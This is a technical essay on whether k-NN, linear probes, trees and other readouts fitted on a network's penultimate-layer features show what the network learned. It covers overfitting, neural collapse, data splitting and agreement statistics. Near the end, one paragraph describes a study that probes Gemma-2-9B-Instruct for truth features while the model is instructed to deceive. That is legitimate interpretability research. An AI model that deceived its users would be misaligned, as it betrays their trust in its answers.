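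k-NN would have matched this network even on features from three blocks before the penultimate layer. The classes were already easy to tell apart at several earlier layers, so a score taken only at the penultimate layer cannot show which layers separated them.

### Linear probes

All of these experiments fit a readout with labels, so some of each score may come from what the readout learns. Researchers first examined this problem closely for linear probes. At layer l, with features h_l(x), a probe computes

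p = softmax(W_l h_l(x) + b_l),

and training adjusts only W_l and b_l to lower the cross-entropy on labelled examples. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the term "probe", found that accuracy increased gradually with depth in trained networks.

A linear probe can have a large capacity. For ten classes, it has 5,130 parameters on 512 penultimate features, the same as the network's head, but 655,370 on an early layer with 64 features at each of 32 × 32 positions. That layer also has more features than CIFAR-10 has training images, so a linear probe on it can in general fit any labels for those images. Its training accuracy would then give no information about the layer, and even its test accuracy would partly depend on the amount of training data.

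### Control tasks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word a random label and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label.

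Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores well on both could be memorising in both. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes with hidden layers were accurate but not very selective, while linear probes were more selective. Accuracy and selectivity could also rank layers differently. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at part-of-speech tagging than probes on its second, but substantially less selective.

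The method needs an adjustment for images. If every photograph had its own random label, no readout could do better than chance on new photographs, so the control would not distinguish one readout from another. One could instead toss a coin for each of CIFAR-100's hundred classes and label all the images in that class "heads" or "tails". Each class's label would be arbitrary but the same in training and test images, as each word's label is in Hewitt and Liang's method.

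If the features formed a hundred tight clusters, one per class, k-NN would be almost perfect on the coin-toss labels, because it could find the right cluster and copy its label. Its selectivity would then be almost zero. A high k-NN score shows that similar examples lie together, but not that the features represent the particular grouping in the labels.

Whether a linear probe would be a better test than k-NN depends on the number of features. With 512 features, the probe could separate a hundred cluster centres under practically any labelling, so it would be no more selective than k-NN. With ten, a counting rule that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows that fewer than one in 10¹⁶ of the possible labellings are linearly separable, so the probe would almost certainly make mistakes where k-NN made none.

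The nearest class-centre rule leaves less room for memorising than k-NN does. For ten classes and 512 features, it stores 5,120 numbers, while k-NN on CIFAR-10 stores 25.6 million. It also has only one centre per label, so on the coin-toss task it would have to represent about fifty scattered clusters by their average. When it does as well as k-NN, as in the later blocks of Harlev and colleagues' network, k-NN's large bank of stored features does not explain the score.

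A tree's capacity depends on its number of splits. With 99 splits, a tree can give each of the hundred clusters its own leaf and fit every coin-toss label. Nine splits give only ten leaves, and if each leaf held ten clusters chosen without regard to their labels, a majority vote would be right for about 62% of clusters. Choosing the splits to suit the labels would improve on this, but ten leaves cannot fit a hundred independent tosses. A small tree that does well on the real classes therefore relies on an arrangement already present in the features.

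For larger trees, a comparison with pixels gives some idea of the tree's own contribution. Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues (2019), in *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms*, fitted trees on MNIST pixels and on features from the second convolutional layer of LeNet5, which is earlier than the penultimate layer:

| Tree | Input | Test accuracy | Average number of leaves |
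|---|---|---|---|
| CART | Pixels | 88.05% | 900 |
| CART | LeNet5 features | 93.32% | 484 |
| Oblique (TAO) | Pixels | 94.74% | 178 |
| Oblique (TAO) | LeNet5 features | 98.22% | 167 |

CART reaches 88% accuracy on raw pixels. Using LeNet5 features instead adds 5.3 points and cuts the number of leaves by about half. For the oblique tree, the features add 3.5 points and hardly change its size. Switching from axis-aligned to oblique splits on pixels adds 6.7 points, more than the features add to either tree. On these digits, then, a tree's accuracy depends at least as much on the type of split as on whether it uses pixels or network features.

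## How overfitting enters the comparison

A classifier overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that new examples do not share. The usual sign is a large generalisation gap, the difference between its accuracy on training data and on new data. When a researcher compares a network with a readout, the features, the head and the readout can each overfit, and the effect on the scores depends on which of them overfit.

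### Features, head or readout

Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a dog with the label "cat". The network can fit this label by changing h so that the photograph's feature vector moves close to those of cats. The features then overfit, and training accuracy rises, but test accuracy can fall because the feature vectors of similar dogs may move too. A readout uses the same features, so it tends to lose about as much test accuracy as the network, and the accuracy gap between them can stay at zero.

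Alternatively, h can leave the photograph's features among those of the dogs, and the head overfits as training adjusts its weights until it outputs "cat" for that photograph. Training accuracy rises as before, but another classifier fitted on the same features may avoid this overfitting and be more accurate than the network on test data.

When the readout overfits, it does well on its fitting data but worse on the test set. The network is unaffected, so the readout falls behind it. This is probably part of the reason OC1's oblique tree did so badly on CIFAR-100.

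In image classifiers, most of the fitting seems to happen in the features. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorisation of a training example (xᵢ, yᵢ) as

mem(i) = P(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ if training includes example i) − P(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ if training leaves it out).

An example's memorisation score is close to 1 when the network gets it right only if it has seen its label. To estimate these scores on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 ResNet-50 networks, each on a random 70% of the 50,000 training images. The score was above 0.25 for 18,099 images. They then trained one ResNet-50 on all the images, froze its features and fitted 4,000 linear heads, each on a random 70% of the images. With this method, only 38 images scored above 0.25.

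A head with over 200,000 weights could have memorised far more than that, but the features had already placed the odd images with their labelled classes, which left the head little to memorise. The test scores fit this explanation. Linear heads fitted on 70% of the images averaged 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.9% for the network that supplied their features. Networks trained from scratch on 70% of the images averaged 72.3%, which is 3.6 points below that network.

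Memorised labels in the features are not always a fault, because some memorisation improves test accuracy. Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorised training images that made the network much more likely to classify a particular test image correctly, often one that looked very similar. Removing these images, which made up at most 1,015 of the training images (about 2%), lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%.

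Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, tracked the features of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer for up to 4,000 passes over the data. They describe three phases, in which the networks first learn general features, then change them to fit atypical and mislabelled examples, and finally keep changing them after fitting every example. In the transformer, these changes happened at about the same time in all layers.

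*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) tests a single layer by resetting it to its initial weights, freezing the others and retraining it on correctly labelled examples only. If the network still gives mislabelled examples their wrong labels, the other layers must already contain what it needs to do so. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, because retraining may have found a different solution. Applied to the head, this test could show that the features alone are enough to reproduce the wrong labels.

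### Accuracy on the fitting data

1-NN and a decision tree grown without a stopping rule both score about 100% on the data they were fitted to, and would do so even if the features were random numbers.

*A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-set Classification* (2026) builds oblique trees on the raw pixels of handwritten digits and converts them into equivalent networks, which classify all the MNIST training digits correctly. The trees have between 278 and 625 splits, depending on how the method chooses them. A perfect training score for a tree on penultimate-layer features is therefore not evidence about those features, although the number of splits may tell us something about them.

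The standard remedy for k-NN is leave-one-out testing, which removes each example from the stored examples before classifying it. This gives a realistic estimate of accuracy when the stored examples resemble new ones, but in the usual comparison with a network they do not.

### A feature bank shaped by its labels

Researchers usually fill the bank with the examples that trained the network. Training moved each of these examples' features towards the head's row for its label, but did not do this for test examples, so the stored vectors tend to lie closer to their own class than new vectors do. Removing an example from the bank does not undo this, because h was already trained on its label.

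The linear heads in Feldman and Zhang's experiment indicate the size of the effect. For all but 38 training images, leaving the image out of a head's training data changed the head's chance of classifying it correctly by no more than 25 percentage points. If the heads were almost perfect on the 70% of training images they were fitted on, they probably also classified most of the other 30% correctly, yet their accuracy on test images was only 75.8%. Cross-validation on these frozen features would probably have given a much higher figure, even though each head would have been tested on images it was not fitted on.

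*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) examines networks trained with some wrong labels. By the end of training, the late features separated the mislabelled images by their wrong labels and no longer by their true ones. In VGG16, correctly labelled training images differed from test images only after layer 14. So the labels affect the features most in the late layers, where the comparison takes its features.

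This is also why the stored examples and the queries violate the Cover–Hart bound's assumption that both come from one distribution. If the leave-one-out error on the bank is zero, the bound would imply that a perfect classifier exists for new images too. High leave-one-out scores are also useless for choosing k, since nearly every value may appear perfect.

The test accuracy of k-NN is not inflated in this way. If the test images play no part in training or in the choice of settings, it is a fair estimate of how well this bank classifies new images. It does not measure whether new images of the same class would be close to each other, because k-NN compares each test image only with training images.

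### Random labels

Cohen and colleagues tested an extreme case of overfitting. They gave the images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 random labels and trained the Wide-ResNet on them. After training, both the network and k-NN reproduced all the random training labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all but 14 (99.972%) on CIFAR-100. On test images, both had chance accuracy, about 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred.

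k-NN's perfect training score is informative here because Cohen and colleagues used 30 neighbours. Suppose that an image counts as one of its own neighbours and that the features ignore the random labels. The other 29 neighbours would then have each of the ten labels about equally often, and the vote would match the image's own label only about one time in five. A score of 100% means that training had gathered images with the same random label together.

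The network and k-NN also predicted the same label for nearly all test images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for about 85% of them on CIFAR-100. Independent guesses would agree 10% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% of the time on CIFAR-100. Each test image probably lands near one of the groups formed during training, and both classifiers output that group's meaningless label.

A network and a classifier fitted on its features can therefore be equally accurate and agree closely even when both overfit completely. Only their absolute test accuracy reveals the problem. The same can happen to a lesser degree with true labels. When Cohen and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) was 39.1 points for the network and 39.7 for k-NN.

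### Collapse on training data and on test data

Neural collapse, as Papyan and colleagues measured it, concerns training examples. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked whether test examples collapse too. They define two versions:

- Strong test collapse: every test example lands on the point that belongs to its most likely class.
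- Weak test collapse: every test example lands on one of the class points, possibly the wrong one.

Both definitions have to hold for a training set of any size. The strong version is practically impossible to satisfy, because even a network trained on ten examples would have to yield the best possible classifier.

Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets until the training loss was almost zero. On training images, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance became very small in many cases, though not on every dataset. On test images, it did not become negligible for any network.

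Hui and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. With more training images, the test features became tighter and the training features less tight. A VGG network on Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern. They point out that the result for training features probably depends on when training stops. With unlimited training time, they expect that training features would collapse completely for every size of training set, while test features would still be tighter with more data.

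A theorem in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) fits this pattern. It bounds the difference between the within-class variance of the training data and that of the whole population to the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per class. Going from 12,500 to 50,000 images multiplies n by four, which halves the bound. The actual difference can be well below the bound, so the theorem does not predict its size.

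For k-NN, a large training set makes the stored training features more like the test features, so leave-one-out scores should become more realistic. The mismatch is likely to be worst on small datasets, where researchers are also most tempted to reuse their training examples.

The degree of collapse also depends on the task. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that Papyan and colleagues measured a variance ratio on training data of about 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. Hill and colleagues, whose networks had not collapsed even after unusually long fine-tuning, found training and held-out ratios within a factor of ten of each other. That difference is much smaller than full collapse would produce, but it could still distort a leave-one-out score considerably.

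### Does parity show that the network has not overfitted?

Let e be the lowest test error that any readout could reach on the features h(x). The network's error is then e + a, where a is the error that the head adds, and the readout's error is e + b. Neither a nor b can be negative. The difference between the two errors is

(e + a) − (e + b) = a − b.

The term e cancels out, so equal accuracy between the two classifiers gives no information about e. If h has overfitted and the classes overlap on new data, e is large, but the two classifiers can still be equally accurate.

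Parity does not show that a is zero either. If the network and k-NN both have an error of 21%, e could be 21% with neither classifier adding any error, or 11% with each adding ten points. If the two classifiers failed for unrelated reasons, it would be a coincidence for both to add the same amount, so parity gives some support to the idea that the head adds little error. Matching several readouts, such as the three that Harlev and colleagues compared, adds less support than their number suggests when the bank of training examples is tightly clustered, because the readouts then use almost the same class points and their errors are not independent.

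A more direct test is to fit a new linear head on examples the network was not trained on. If the old head had overfitted, the new one should do better. Hill and colleagues ran this kind of test on four datasets, including one of land birds and water birds in which most birds appear against their typical background. They measured accuracy on the group the network classified least accurately, such as water birds on land. When the new examples had the same mix of groups as the training set, a new head gave no reliable improvement over a network trained on all the data.

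When the groups in the new examples were more evenly balanced, accuracy on the hardest group improved greatly, so the features must have contained useful information that the original head did not use well. A comparison of average accuracy could easily miss this fault in the head. The fault is not quite overfitting, because the link between birds and backgrounds also holds in new data with the same mix.

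### When the readout beats the network

A readout can beat the network on the same features only if the head adds some error, that is, if a is greater than b. One has to rule out chance before drawing this conclusion. Notley and Magdon-Ismail report that a support vector machine on a network's features beat the network by about 0.01 percentage points, which would be about one image in a test set of 10,000, and they take this as evidence that the features allow better performance.

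Gains are much larger when some training labels are wrong. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) randomised some of the training labels, then used the corrupted labels both to train networks and to fit readouts at each layer. Their main readout assigns a new vector to the class whose training vectors span the subspace closest to it. With one exception, it scored well above the network on true test labels in at least one layer. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best result more than doubled the network's accuracy, a relative improvement of 119%. They also compared five other readouts, including k-NN and the nearest class-centre rule, and many of these had similar accuracy.

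These gains do not necessarily mean that the head caused the network's errors, because the best layer was not always the penultimate one. Ketha and Ramaswamy also trained without common safeguards against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping, which left the readouts more room to improve on the network.

A readout that takes a vote among neighbours can be more accurate than the labels it was fitted on. Suppose 40% of the images in a ten-class dataset get a random label. One in ten of these gets its true label by chance, so 36% of all labels are wrong, and each wrong class accounts for 4%. If a layer still groups images by what they show, about 64% of a cat's neighbours are labelled "cat" and about 4% have each of the other labels. A vote among 30 neighbours is then almost always right, whereas 1-NN is right only 64% of the time. Once later layers group the mislabelled images with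 their wrong classes, the vote can no longer correct them.

Galanti and colleagues found the same contrast with the nearest class-centre rule. On CIFAR-10, the rule could separate the training images by their given labels at the penultimate layer, even with 75% of the labels corrupted. On test images, the corrupted labels tended to affect the rule at intermediate layers less than they affected the network.

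Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues found an especially large difference between layers in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022). They trained networks on completely random labels, then ran k-NN using stored examples with their true labels. On CIFAR-10, k-NN accuracy for a ResNet-18 fell from 40.6% before training to 12.4% afterwards, so fitting random labels had destroyed most of what was useful in its features. When they repeated the training on random labels with data augmentation, which varies each image by cropping, flipping and recolouring it, k-NN scored 76.2%.

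These scores come from an encoder that feeds into a small network with one hidden layer, which Anagnostidis and colleagues call the projector. With features from the projector's layers, k-NN reproduced the random labels and was at chance on the true ones. The penultimate layer, strictly speaking, is inside the projector, so its features had overfitted completely while the encoder's remained useful. The result therefore depends heavily on which layer the features come from.

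### Separate data for each step

A sound comparison divides the labelled examples into four sets and uses each for one purpose. With 60,000 photographs in ten equally common classes, the division could be:

| Photographs | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 35,000 | Train the network |
| 10,000 | Fill the feature bank, grow the tree and fit a new linear head |
| 5,000 | Choose k, the distance, the tree's size and when to stop training |
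| 10,000 | Compare the final accuracies, once |

Suppose the network has collapsed, so that the features of all training photographs in a class lie at a single point, apart from tiny random differences. A new photograph's features land at the point for its own class 92% of the time and otherwise at one of the other nine, each equally often. This condition is called weak test collapse. Real networks only approximate it, but it simplifies the arithmetic. The head scores 100% on the training photographs and 92% on new ones.

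With a bank of training photographs, every label at a point is the same, so k-NN scores 92% on the test set for any reasonable k. With a bank of separate photographs, 8% of the labels at each point belong to other classes. 1-NN is right if the query and its neighbour are both at the right point, or if both are at the same wrong point and have the same true class:

0.92² + 0.08²/9 ≈ 0.847.

A vote among 30 neighbours almost always picks the majority label at the point, so it scores 92%.

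| Feature bank | k | Leave-one-out accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's training photographs | 1 | 100% | 92% |
| Network's training photographs | 30 | 100% | 92% |
| Separate photographs | 1 | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Separate photographs | 30 | 92% | 92% |

On the training photographs, leave-one-out accuracy is eight points too high and does not help in choosing k. On the separate photographs it is correct, and k = 30 would clearly do best on the 5,000 photographs used for choosing settings. The Cover–Hart bound also holds again. The lowest possible error is 8%, so the bound puts 1-NN's error between 8% and 15.3%, and here it is 15.3%. The leave-one-out error of zero on the training photographs is outside this range.

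This may explain why the CIFAR-10 scores of Cohen and colleagues stayed at about 95.2% for every k, since their bank consisted of training images. If their test images had behaved like the new photographs in the example, a bank of images not used for training would have lowered the 1-NN score to about 90.7%. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because a test image's exact position partly indicates whether it is a doubtful case.

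A fully grown tree has the same problem as 1-NN. Fitted on the training photographs, it stops after nine splits and scores 92%. Fitted on the separate photographs, it keeps splitting to isolate the 8% that are at the wrong points, using tiny, meaningless differences, and its test accuracy falls to roughly that of 1-NN. Getting back to nine splits requires a size limit chosen on the third set. The tree that Mouton and Davel found for handwritten digits probably has only nine splits partly because it was fitted on the network's own training data. With digits that the network had not trained on, about 2% of examples would have fallen in the wrong leaves, and a tree that splits until every leaf is pure would have kept growing.

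The new linear head is a control, because it uses the same 10,000 photographs as k-NN and the tree. If all three beat the original head, the original head has probably overfitted. If only the tree does worse, the cause is probably the tree itself. If all of them score 92% while the network scores 100% on its training photographs, the eight-point gap comes mainly from the features.

Holding back data makes the network less accurate. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 72.3%. On a small dataset, a researcher can rotate which data is held back and train a new network each time. The accuracies can be averaged, but the feature vectors cannot be combined in one bank, because the same coordinate can represent different things in each network.

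Networks that learn without labels need less separation of data. It is enough to use separate data for the bank, the choice of settings and the final test, as *When Softmax Fails at the Top* does. Such a network may still treat its training images differently from new ones, but it cannot have sorted them by labels it never received.

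## Whether equal accuracy means the same predictions

Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of test images could fail on the same images or on different ones. If their errors don't overlap at all, they disagree on 10% of the test set. This is the maximum, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, that if two classifiers both have accuracy α, the share of inputs that both get right can be anywhere from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. They compared language models before and after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and found that individual answers often changed even when accuracy did not.

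Two classifiers can also have high agreement just because both are accurate. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that if two classifiers are each 95% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, they are still both right or both wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of inputs.

### Testing the difference in accuracy

Before asking about agreement, a researcher has to decide whether two accuracies count as equal. For an accuracy a measured on n test images, the standard error is

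√(a(1 − a)/n) = √(0.95 × 0.05/10,000) ≈ 0.0022,

or 0.22 percentage points. This is the typical error that comes from the choice of test images. It is the wrong yardstick for the difference between a network and a readout, though, because both classify the same images. An unusually hard test set lowers both scores.

Only the images that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses these images alone. Let b be the number that only the network gets right and c the number that only the readout gets right. If the two are equally accurate, each of these images is like a coin toss between them. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) both calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly when b + c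 is below 25, and otherwise use

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c).

Three invented results on 10,000 images show how the test behaves. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two classifiers are really equally accurate.

| Only network right | Only readout right | Difference in accuracy | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.15 points | 7.84 | 0.005 |
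| 480 | 465 | 0.15 points | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.97 |

An accuracy gap of 0.15 points is good evidence of a real difference if the classifiers rarely disagree, but no evidence if they often do. In the bottom row, the classifiers are equally accurate but disagree a thousand times. The test cannot detect this because it only compares accuracy.

A high p-value also doesn't show that the two classifiers are equally accurate. With 945 images that exactly one of them gets right, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.31 percentage points, so the test would miss a true gap of half a point more than half the time.

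### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Cohen and colleagues measured agreement between the network and k-NN directly, with three quantities:

- MC ("mutually correct") is the share of the network's correct predictions that k-NN also gets right.
- ME ("mutually erroneous") is the share of the network's errors on which k-NN predicts the same wrong class.
- P_SAME is the share of all images on which the two predict the same class.

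If acc is the network's accuracy, then

P_SAME = MC · acc + ME · (1 − acc).

For the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, MC was 0.999, ME was 0.965 and accuracy was 0.952, which gives

0.999 × 0.952 + 0.965 × 0.048 ≈ 0.9974.

Cohen and colleagues report a P_SAME, the share of test images given the same label by the network and k-NN, of 0.9971. Rounding can account for the difference, since an MC of 0.999 could be anything from 0.9985 to 0.9995. At 0.9971, the two classifiers disagree on 29 of the 10,000 test images, whereas classifiers with the same accuracies could disagree on up to about 950. P_SAME was 0.9998 on MNIST, which is two disagreements, and 0.981 on CIFAR-100, which is 190.

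With LeNet, MC was again close to 1 but ME was only about 0.8. A change like this barely affects P_SAME. If the Wide-ResNet's ME on CIFAR-10 had been 0.8, its P_SAME would still have been 0.989. Cohen and colleagues interpret LeNet's ME as a 20% chance that the network and k-NN give different wrong answers, but by their definition the 20% also includes images that k-NN gets right.

ME is stronger evidence of a connection than MC because two classifiers can agree on a correct answer simply by being accurate. Suppose k-NN were 95% accurate, but its mistakes were unrelated to the network's and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. MC would then be 0.95, and ME would be 0.05/9, or about 0.006. The measured values are 0.999 for MC and 0.965 for ME, so nearly all the evidence of a connection comes from ME.

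A second network trained from a different random start would be a better baseline than unrelated mistakes, which are too easy to beat because some photographs are hard for any classifier. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites an approximate rule that two such networks disagree on about as many inputs as each gets wrong. Two networks with 95% accuracy would then disagree on about 5% of images. If they never gave different wrong answers to the same image, each would be right on 2.5% of images that the other got wrong, and they would make the same mistake on another 2.5%. ME would then be 0.5, and any images with two different wrong answers would lower it. k-NN therefore follows the Wide-ResNet much more closely than a second Wide-ResNet probably would.

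k-NN and the head probably agree because they receive the same features. If h maps a cat photo close to photos of dogs, both will probably predict "dog". A high ME therefore suggests that most mistakes come from h, which equal accuracy could not show. A high ME does not mean the features are good, since the two also agreed closely on CIFAR-10 after training on random labels.

Cohen's kappa (named after a different Cohen) corrects for chance agreement. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, apply it to whether two classifiers are right or wrong on each input:

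κ = (p_obs − p_exp)/(1 − p_exp),

where p_obs is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected from unrelated mistakes. For the Wide-ResNet and k-NN on CIFAR-10, the published figures imply a κ of roughly 0.97 or more. Klein and colleagues prove that, when accuracies are equal, κ has a simple meaning. It equals the share of responses that one classifier would have to copy from the other, if it answered independently the rest of the time.

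κ can reach 1 only if the two classifiers have equal accuracy, so it is easier to interpret when their accuracies match. But κ does not depend on which wrong class each classifier picks. If two classifiers fail on exactly the same images but never give the same wrong answer, κ is 1 and ME is zero.

Both measures are unreliable when there are few errors. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 test inputs, a 95% confidence interval for κ can be 0.2 wide. On CIFAR-10, ME is computed from about 478 errors and has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. On a digit benchmark with 60 errors, an ME of 0.8 would have a standard error of 5 percentage points.

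### Neighbours as explanations

If k-NN nearly always predicts what the network predicts, the network might work by comparing each input with similar training examples. Cohen and colleagues propose that training builds information about neighbours into the weights, making the network an efficient way to search for the nearest ones. If so, a user who asks why the network called a photograph a dog could be shown the most similar training photographs as the explanation.

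*Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) compared the network's label with that of the single nearest neighbour on 1,000 test images. Agreement rose from 96.2% at the first layer to 99.8% at the last on MNIST, and from 32.8% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10. The last CIFAR-10 layer appears to be the classification head, and agreement on the features that enter it was 87.7%.

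The high figure for MNIST's first layer mostly reflects how easy digits are, since k-NN is about 97% accurate even on pixels. The CIFAR-10 figure is far below the 99.7% that Cohen and colleagues found, although both groups used a Wide-ResNet. Chance cannot explain the gap, because using 1,000 images adds only about one point of standard error, so Wide-ResNets do not always agree closely with k-NN. Using one neighbour instead of 30 may contribute to the gap, as may differences in training.

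Yadav and Chaudhuri then took 500 test images, removed each one's nearest neighbours from the training set, and retrained the network from scratch. For comparison, they took 100 test images and removed the training images that mattered most according to influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. The table gives the percentage of test images whose predicted label changed.

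| Training images removed | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nearest neighbours | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | 21.2% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 23.4% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, most influential | 23% | 19% | 22% | 19% | 21% |

Removing one neighbour changed a fifth of CIFAR-10 predictions, but removing twenty had no more effect, so these changes may not be strong evidence that neighbours matter. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images hold enough information to make up for the loss. That could explain why labels stay the same, but not why removing a single image changes a fifth of them.

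Retraining itself is a more likely cause. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control of retraining the network without removing anything. By the approximate rule above, a network that gets 20% of images wrong would change about 20% of its labels after retraining on the same data. They do not give the network's accuracy, but the original and retrained networks' error rates on these images must add up to at least 23% for 23% of labels to change.

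Two other results suggest the same cause. Removing influential images changed about as many labels, even though the search for them covered only 1,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, the average loss on the test images fell after their neighbours were removed, and the loss rose for only about 30% of the test images. If the neighbours had been supporting the predictions, the average loss should have risen. The original network may have come from a slightly poor training run.

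Some studies use better designs. *ReuScope* (2026), an audit of a dataset of medical video frames, removes near neighbours in one condition and the same number of distant examples in three control conditions, matched by video and class. *LoRIF* (2026), which traces language-model predictions to training data, repeats its removal experiment with 50 random seeds. Within each seed, the full run and the runs missing one example use the same starting weights and data order. *MAGIC* (2025) instead examines how one particular trained model depends on its data, which avoids averaging over the randomness of training.

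Until someone runs controls like these for k-NN, a user can learn from the neighbours which training images have similar features, but not which ones led to the prediction.

### High average fidelity

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one, and its fidelity is how closely their outputs match. Unlike a readout fitted on true labels, a surrogate is usually fitted on the network's predictions. Recent studies of surrogates show how a high average fidelity can be misleading.

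Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. Eshbaugh measured fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the real costs, on which the network scored 0.87 and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78. The surrogate reproduced most of the network's behaviour without keeping its advantage over the linear model.

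The accuracies of two classifiers cannot differ by more than the rate at which their predictions disagree. At 99.7% agreement, k-NN's accuracy must be within 0.3 points of the network's. At 92%, the gap can be as large as 8 points. If the network scored 95% and a simple baseline 90%, a surrogate that agreed with the network on 92% of inputs could still score 87%, which is below the baseline.

An average also doesn't show where two models disagree. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small network on a two-dimensional problem, picked 50 points on its decision boundary, and fitted a logistic model around each one to imitate the network. The mean squared difference between the network's probabilities and the logistic models' was 0.1094 close to the chosen points and 0.0536 over the whole surrounding region. Only 4.3% of the evaluation points were close, so they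 barely affected the average.

Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, found a similar pattern in an image classifier. AtomEx explains one class at a time with a scorecard. It divides an image into recurring visual components, such as wheels or rows of windows, and adds up points for those that cover enough of the image. Across twenty randomly chosen ImageNet classes, the scorecards' average agreement with the classifier was 98.4%, with equal weight given to images the classifier accepted and images it rejected.

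However, most of the rejected images were easy. Before fitting each scorecard, Tredowicz and colleagues trained a more flexible surrogate to find the components, and they examined where it disagreed with the classifier. For beagles and school buses, the surrogate agreed on 99–100% of the images that the classifier rejected by a wide margin, but on only 51–80% of those that the classifier rejected narrowly. The second range is rough because there were just 13 and 5 such images. A larger test used images from the five classes most similar to each of the twenty. The surrogate rejected only 65.3% of them on average, although the classifier rejected nearly all.

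The same could be true of k-NN on CIFAR-10. If the network's two highest scores were almost tied on 100 test images and all 29 disagreements were among these, agreement on those images would be 71%. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) proposes measuring disagreement within a band around the original network's decision boundary. For k-NN, this should supplement the overall figure, because a stored example with a wrong label can create a small region of the wrong class far from the network's boundary, and a test confined to the band would miss it.

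### Whether the network uses what the readout finds

Even if the network and a classifier fitted on its features made the same prediction on every input, they might compute it differently. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* proves that a two-class k-NN classifier can be written as a small neural network that combines linear comparisons through ranked minimum and maximum operations. This network makes the same decision on every input as a search through stored examples, so predictions alone cannot distinguish the two.

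A related objection comes from research on probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that later layers may never use the property that a probe detects. The probe may also be detecting something merely correlated with that property, as a word's frequency is with its part of speech.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had to label statements "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features and ranked them twice, by their alignment with an existing truth probe and by their effect on the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

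They then removed features and let the model continue. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with about 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. The contrast was smaller in a repeat test with five random seeds, at 10.5% against 5.9%. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Qwen3 14B, where a linear rule could often recover a word's broader category from directions that only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

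This objection is weaker at the penultimate layer. Layer 20 of Gemma is followed by many other layers, which might not use the information a probe detects. The penultimate-layer features go straight into the head, whose weights are known, so a researcher can calculate exactly how each feature affects each score.

The head and k-NN receive the same features, but the head uses fewer dimensions of the feature space. The predicted class depends only on the differences between scores, and for ten classes, nine weighted sums of the features determine all of these differences. The Wide-ResNet has 640 features, so at least 631 of the 640 dimensions have no effect on its predictions. The k-NN distance includes all 640. To test whether k-NN relies on the dimensions that the head doesn't use, one could run it again on only the nine that the head uses. A large drop in accuracy would mean that it does.

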